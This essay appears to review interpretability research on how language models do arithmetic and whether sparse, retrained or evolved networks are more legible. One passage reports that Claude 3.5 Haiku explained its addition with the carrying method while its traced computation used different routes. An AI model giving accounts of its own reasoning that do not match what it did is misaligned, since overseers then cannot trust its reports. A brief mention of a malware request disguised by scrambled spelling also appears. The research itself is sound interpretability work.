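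To find out how, the team examined individual neurons. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough for nearly the same performance. One neuron raised the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction lay in that range. Others responded when a number was even or the result had a particular remainder. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

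Removing every neuron that followed one kind of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still got most of the covered problems right, as we would expect if several rules support each answer. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

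The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected mistakes where the model had too few rules. In the problems it got wrong, the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower. The researchers also acknowledge that people chose the categories, so a neuron whose activity rises and falls in a regular wave could have ended up under "results with remainder 4" even if the wave describes it better.

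### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from waves instead. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In each model, the encoding of a number a was close to a weighted combination of nine quantities:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

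Each value of T places the numbers around a circle that repeats every T numbers, and the linear term a stretches the circles into a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by a version of the Clock, the rotation method that small networks learn for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert that helix into an answer.

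To test the encoding, they ran GPT-J on a problem with one number changed, then inserted an encoding of the original number. Inserting the model's own activations raised the original answer's score by 8.34 points at the best layer. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21 points, or 86% as much, while a fit that used powers of a instead of waves raised it by only 3.09. They also found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When they replaced the inputs to those neurons with formulas built from the waves, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance.

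Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J does the multiplication that the Clock requires. They also accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model combines. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama, the most accurate of the three models.

### Two routes to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They used circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail:

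1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of the model's MLP blocks with a few active features from a large dictionary.
2. For one prompt, draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the answer. Add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and hold the attention patterns fixed.
3. Remove the least influential parts of the graph, and group features that play similar roles.
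4. Change those features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers and gives an estimate near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" leads to the result "ends in 5". Exactly one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so an estimate within about five of the sum is enough to pick out 95.

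When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the routes are separate than that the model does the exact digit arithmetic.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the column method, including carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two routes in that conversation, so Haiku's explanation did not match its calculation. Haiku presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while training shaped the calculation separately.

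The "6 plus 9" feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active when Haiku completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year should be 1995, which is 36 added to the journal's base year of 1959. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. A rule memorised for written sums would not affect the year in a citation. How the model identifies that a citation requires addition remains unexplained.

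### Whether the accounts conflict

The three accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires for sums of 4, 14, 24 and so on follows a heuristic about the last digit, but it also follows a wave with a period of 10. We can see how circles produce Haiku's two routes by scoring possible answers to 36 + 59 as the Clock does, with equal weight on each circle:

| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
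|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circle with period 100 gives the rough size but barely distinguishes 95 from 94. The shorter circles determine the last digit but can't distinguish 95 from 85. None of the circles can distinguish 95 from 195, so that distinction must come from the straight part of the helix or something else.

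Ameisen and colleagues interpret the helix similarly, as a version of their high-precision and low-precision routes. They agree with Nikankin and colleagues that the features are heuristics, but call the result a "Graph of Heuristics" because the heuristics feed into one another in a definite order. That order makes the account more like an algorithm, since a person can follow the steps from the inputs to the answer.

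Some disagreement remains, because Haiku has features for answers that start with 9 or 95, which the waves can't account for. The tools also bias researchers toward different answers. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold, so it can't detect a sum of exactly 5 directly from the two numbers. If it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because together those pairs contain the same four inputs. The transcoder therefore needs intermediate features for particular cases, such as "6 plus 9". Even if a model multiplied two waves together, a transcoder might represent the result as a table.

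We can't settle the disagreement by comparing how much each account explains, because the figures measure different things:

| Study | Models | What the main figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | 91% of important neurons match a rule |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Wave formulas keep about 75% of the chosen neurons' performance in GPT-J |
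| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No overall share for addition; interventions mostly match the graph |

### A calculator that several tasks share

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Goodfire and several universities, provides stronger evidence for a reusable procedure. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it encodes the months in a circle and could in principle answer by moving six places around it.

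They showed this by moving part of the model's internal activity between prompts. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to a question about months, and activity from a question about August made it answer "14" to an unrelated sum. The same layer handled weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. The circle of months appeared at the end of the prompt only several layers after the model had done the addition. A clear pattern in how a model stores information therefore doesn't show that the model computes with that pattern.

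Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP block, accounted for most of that block's contribution to addition. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the block left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum for its own period.

In the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the neurons take one number through their gate and the other through their second weighted sum. Since a gated neuron multiplies these two values, this may be the kind of multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J, which has no gated neurons. In ordinary addition, however, all 28 neurons take both numbers through both the gate and the second weighted sum, so the step is less clear.

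Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes this as a general-purpose addition module. It also says the evidence is incomplete, because steering the model's answers required enlarging the circles to many times their natural size. The paper covers only one model and doesn't explain how Llama converts 14 to February.

### How the accounts do on the two tests

The conversion to months seems to be the weak part of the procedure. Llama answered 82% of the month questions correctly for offsets of up to a year, and most of its errors came when the answer passed December. The team also asked about longer periods, such as twenty months after October. When Llama got a month question wrong, it had still computed the right sum 63% of the time. The adding step thus works better on unusual questions than the conversion does.

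When the researchers moved activity from the August question into a sum, the model became more likely to answer 114 as well as 14. This result fits the circles especially well because every period they found divides 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle. The team suggests that Llama never represents the hundreds in these questions because it can answer without them. A list of unrelated rules would give us no particular reason to expect this error.

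Errors can also come from an algorithm that runs on unreliable parts. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies sums of several numbers and proposes that models store the carry as a continuous quantity, which noise can push over a threshold. In 17 + 28 + 34, the last digits add up to 19, so the carry is 1. If a model stores the carry as 1.9 and noise moves it past 2, the answer will be 89 instead of 79, even though the model could have done the rest of the sum correctly. The paper also reports a check that catches and corrects some of these errors. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama's imperfect accuracy with the robustness of a true algorithm, but people who know the column method also make mistakes in carrying. The pattern of a model's errors is therefore better evidence of whether it uses an algorithm than the number of errors is.

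These accounts are shorter than lookup tables but far longer than the column method. Nikankin and colleagues identify 3,200 neurons for addition, which cover about 500,000 problems with sums of up to 1,000. Ameisen and colleagues list 2,931 features that matter for two-digit addition in a small 18-layer model. The list of 28 neurons in Llama is much shorter, but it covers only one layer.

These counts don't show how the description grows as numbers get longer, because each study used a fixed range of numbers. Most of the models also read each number as a single token, so they never had to combine digits, which is where the column method has its advantage. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. A better test would give one such model numbers of two to ten digits and count the neurons it needs at each length. If the model used an algorithm,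 the count should rise slowly or not at all, and accuracy should not collapse just beyond the lengths common in training. A network that had only fitted its training range, as in direct fit, should fail at those longer lengths.

### How much circuit tracing leaves out

Addition is also unusually well suited to circuit tracing, because researchers can plot a feature's activity on every two-digit problem. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published examples are a biased sample.

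Some of the remaining computation is in the error nodes, which affect other parts of the graph but have no explained inputs of their own. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token, and left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse. The method can therefore fail on the unusual inputs that would help distinguish algorithms from heuristics.

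Holding attention fixed hides other steps. When Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, it picks option B, 1945. The graph shows information flowing from option B to the answer, but not how the model identified B as correct. This gap is serious if an algorithm's main step is choosing which tokens to attend to.

The transcoder may also reach the same output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks in the small 18-layer model with their best transcoder. On prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's about half the time. For individual prompts, they corrected the errors so that the outputs matched exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ. When they changed a feature, the effects one layer later were similar in the graph and in the real model, but they diverged more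 in later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of a graph survives as they shorten it. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining features account for, was:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The first 27 nodes contribute more to completeness than the next 209 combined. We would expect this if Nanda and colleagues are right about a legible core with a messy tail, though completeness does not measure how well the graph predicts behaviour. The result also comes from a single prompt, and the graph describes only that prompt. If every prompt needs a new graph, the full description grows with the number of prompts, as a lookup table would.

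### Steps in a larger computation

Outside arithmetic, circuit tracing has found step-by-step computation alongside shortcuts. Like Llama in Arora and colleagues' experiment, Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, by way of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, and they found several mechanisms running in parallel on almost every prompt. In medical questions, some of these mechanisms looked clinically sound and others less so.

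When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes chooses the final word of the second line before starting that line. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". A person can describe this method in one sentence, as choosing a rhyme and then writing towards it. Such features appeared in only about half of the poems examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder failed to capture the plan.

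Geometry seems to matter in tasks other than addition. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes how a model decides when to start a new line of text. Attention heads compare the number of characters so far with the maximum line length by rotating the curve on which the model stores the count. This is another short procedure that would be hard to recognise from a list of the neurons involved.

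Anthropic's work on an internal workspace suggests where step-by-step reasoning might take place. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) uses "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness, for the small set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with. The team used the Jacobian lens to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). *The Model's Inner Stage* (Goltsev, 2026) reports that ablating this workspace destroyed flexible reasoning but left the model able to write fluent text.

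This would fit a model that runs short, flexible procedures in the workspace and relies on many heuristics elsewhere. But the workspace contains intermediate results, such as "Texas", and listing them does not explain how the model gets from one to the next. The lens also picks out concepts that the model could put into words, so its findings will tend to be readable. It could easily miss a step such as rotation around a circle with a period of 5, which has no everyday name.

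## Whether training can make networks legible, and at what cost

Most of the methods described so far take a trained network as it is. If networks are untidy because of how developers usually train them, training them differently might make them legible. Researchers have tried setting most of a network's weights to zero, improving an old network's architecture, and letting people breed networks instead of training them towards a target. All three approaches produced something more legible than usual, but the researchers disagree about why ordinary networks are untidy.

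### Keeping most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, so the model can easily spread one concept over many neurons. To make this harder, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

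They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it:

1. Give each node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron or a single number that an attention head or MLP block uses.
2. Fix every switched-off node at its average activation over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of active nodes.
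4. Count the non-zero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

A circuit normally had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right token. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

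Part of this difference may come from how the team counted connections, because they removed nodes rather than individual connections. If ten nodes in a dense model feed ten others, all 100 connections count, even if only a few matter.

### A circuit with nine connections

One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine connections. It relies on an attention head, which compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token and copies a "value" from the tokens that match. The steps are:

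1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. The attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value, so it copies a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
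4. The model uses the sign of that number to choose the closing mark.

A person can follow this account down to the individual weights. The two neurons and the head's key and value have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could understand the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens with the same two opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one.

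The team confirmed that long lists fool the full model in this way. They also fooled it by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These results strongly support the explanation, because it predicted mistakes on inputs that nobody had used to develop it. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, which suggests those models might use an average too.

The bracket circuit is harder to separate from the rest of the network. Its main components have 283 outside connections, and parts the team left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. In circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. The team analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

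*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable, far more than in dense models. It also counts every zero weight as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall share less informative. If only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable even if no one can explain any of the non-zero ones.

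### The price of sparsity

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues could get both smaller circuits and better predictions by making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. For example, spreading 10 million non-zero weights across 100,000 neurons instead of 10,000 gives each neuron about 100 connections instead of 1,000. But the team found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

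Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better training methods could reduce this, since many neurons in the current models end up doing nothing. Hardware is a more lasting problem, because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's weights are scattered. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion otherwise. The team concludes that training a leading model with sparse weights will not be feasible.

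A less demanding option is to use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. The team trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and the dense model's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the dense model uses related information, but not that it follows the same steps.

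The training data also favoured simple circuits. GPT-4 models wrote all of the code, and the team designed more than a quarter of it to be especially simple and repetitive. Closing a string follows a short rule, but much of what a language model has to learn does not. Sparse weights might make it easier to find where a model stores arbitrary facts, but they can't reduce the number of facts it needs.

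### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a network's tidiness depends on the path it took while learning. The paper studies tiny networks that each draw one picture. A network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every position also produces a picture, which shows everything the neuron does.

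Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed a user 15 pictures, and the user chose one or more as parents. The site altered the parents' networks by changing weights or adding neurons and connections. Users could publish their pictures for others to continue breeding. They chose whatever looked interesting, and one line of pictures eventually led to a picture of a skull.

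Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to produce the same picture. The two skulls looked identical, but the networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's hidden neurons showed disorderly patterns, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

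The difference also showed when the team changed one weight at a time. In the evolved skull, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In an evolved picture of an apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke any symmetry.

We can see why by imagining a network that begins by removing the sign of x, the horizontal distance from the centre:

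colour at (x, y) = g(|x|, y)

The colour is the same at x and −x whatever g does, so changing a weight in g can't break the symmetry. A network that draws the two sides separately needs the same change in two places to stay symmetrical. The evolved network reuses most of its calculation for both sides, though the real skull isn't perfectly symmetrical.

The paper calls the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits one concept into separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another. It proposes that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, perhaps even in large language models. In the skull image's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, so later features could build on it, whereas gradient descent fitted the network to the finished image from the start.

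### Objections to the skull experiment

Kumar and colleagues tested two technical objections. The first was that the evolved networks use unusual functions such as sines, but networks trained with only ReLU neurons were fractured too. The second was that the trained network might have orderly features spread across several neurons. The main patterns across combinations of neurons were only slightly more orderly, and changing weights in random combinations still distorted the trained skull, whereas the evolved skull kept its symmetry.

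The objection that the trained network had little reason to learn symmetry is harder to answer. The network trained on all 65,536 pixels, so it never had to predict the colour of one it hadn't seen. The networks that learned modular addition had to solve problems they hadn't trained on, and they needed weight decay or a similar pressure to do so. The skull network's training procedure, as described, includes no such pressure. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls, or complete one from its left half, might learn symmetry by ordinary training.

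The team agrees that more examples might unify a fractured representation, and suggests training one network on several skulls. However, they argue that examples will always be scarce at the frontiers of knowledge, where people most want AI to have new ideas. This concern is reasonable, but it would apply to far fewer cases than the original hypothesis.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the learning path from the effect of sparsity. The evolved network had few connections, while the network trained by gradient descent could use all the connections between neighbouring layers. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this difference alone could matter. Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the original evolved design, but all three attempts failed to reproduce the skull. Some earlier evidence that the path matters comes from Woolley and Stanley, who in 2011 ran the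 same kind of evolution with a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target and got networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. Aiming at a target may therefore be more harmful than gradient descent, though a network's size is only a rough sign of disorder.

The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different mechanisms for the two questions, but it could also have used one mechanism that received less reliable information about the animals. GPT-4 did not make the mistake. Feucht and colleagues found the opposite of fracture in Llama 3.1 8B, where the same neurons add ordinary numbers, months and hours.

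A transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello is a better example, because researchers examined its internal computations. They found many rules for particular squares, such as how to update B4, C4 and D4 after a move at A4, instead of one rule for the whole board. But a transformer has no built-in way to apply the same weights to every square, so its architecture may explain the separate rules as much as its training does.

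### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

Networks may not need a special kind of training to become legible. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements, the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. He describes the improvements as ordinary ones that designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, not to make them readable.

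*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* explains that the network predates batch normalisation and Adam, a method for adjusting weights, both of which make deep networks much easier to train. The paper suggests that some early neurons are messy because the training signal did not reach them well.

The rise from almost no legible neurons to nearly all probably overstates the effect of the architecture, because the tools for studying neurons also improved. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, describes the original InceptionV1 as much more legible with the new tools. The architecture still seems to matter, since retraining the original design still produces messy deep layers. Researchers could separate the two effects by using the same tools on both versions and not telling raters which version each neuron came from.

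Improvements to training don't always make single neurons easier to describe. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation made units less selective for particular classes, and comparisons of image classifiers show that more accurate ones can have less interpretable units. Adding Cammarata's changes one at a time would show which helped.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Leiphone describes a more extreme test, in which he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The network has no residual stream to carry information around this layer. All ten neurons were legible but broader than those in the original layer. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

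This is evidence against the idea that networks start packing unrelated features together whenever they run out of neurons. However, this packing, called superposition, is most useful for features that rarely occur together, and curves are common in photographs. A similar cut to a late layer, where neurons detect things like dog breeds, would be a stronger test. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much accuracy the network lost, since it could have kept its neurons simple by discarding information.

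Modern language models have many improvements that InceptionV1 lacked, which may help explain why recent audits found most of their neurons readable. But in inneratom-ai's counts, larger models still use more neurons per token. Better architecture may therefore make individual neurons clearer without making the full explanation shorter.

### Testing the explanations against one another

The results are less contradictory than they seem, because the researchers measured different things:

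| | Weight-sparse transformers | Retrained InceptionV1 | Evolved pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected cause of untidiness | Concepts spread over too many connections | Poor architecture | Training straight towards a target |
| Evidence of legibility | Few connections per task | Most neurons easy to describe | Changing one weight has an orderly effect |
| Cost | 100–1,000 times the computation | No increase in model size or data | People choose the parents, and no equivalent exists for large models |

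A network can be legible by one of these measures and not by another. Suppose a model has one set of neurons for counting apples and another for counting bricks. Every neuron could be easy to describe and both circuits could be small, but Kumar and colleagues would call the model fractured, because it has learned the same skill twice. Someone who understood how it counts apples would still have to study how it counts bricks.

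The researchers disagree about superposition. Gao and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a dense model approximates a much larger sparse one, which would be a good reason to train the sparse one directly. If Cammarata is right, they are giving up a lot to get readable neurons that ordinary training can provide. Sparse training might still be worthwhile for making the connections between neurons readable. Arora and colleagues' verb circuit in Llama contains few neurons, but each neuron in a dense model like Llama has thousands of weights.

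The skull network is small enough for researchers to compare all three explanations. They could train one version with modern architectural improvements. They could start another with all its connections and gradually set most of them to zero, which might avoid the failures seen when the network was sparse from the start. They could train a third on the skull's ancestors in order, beginning with the first symmetrical shapes. Changing the weights of each trained network would then show which approach had preserved the symmetry.

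If the third approach were the only one that worked, it would be hard to apply to language models. They learn arithmetic and calculus from the same data at the same time, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that anyone could work out the best order for everything a model has to learn.
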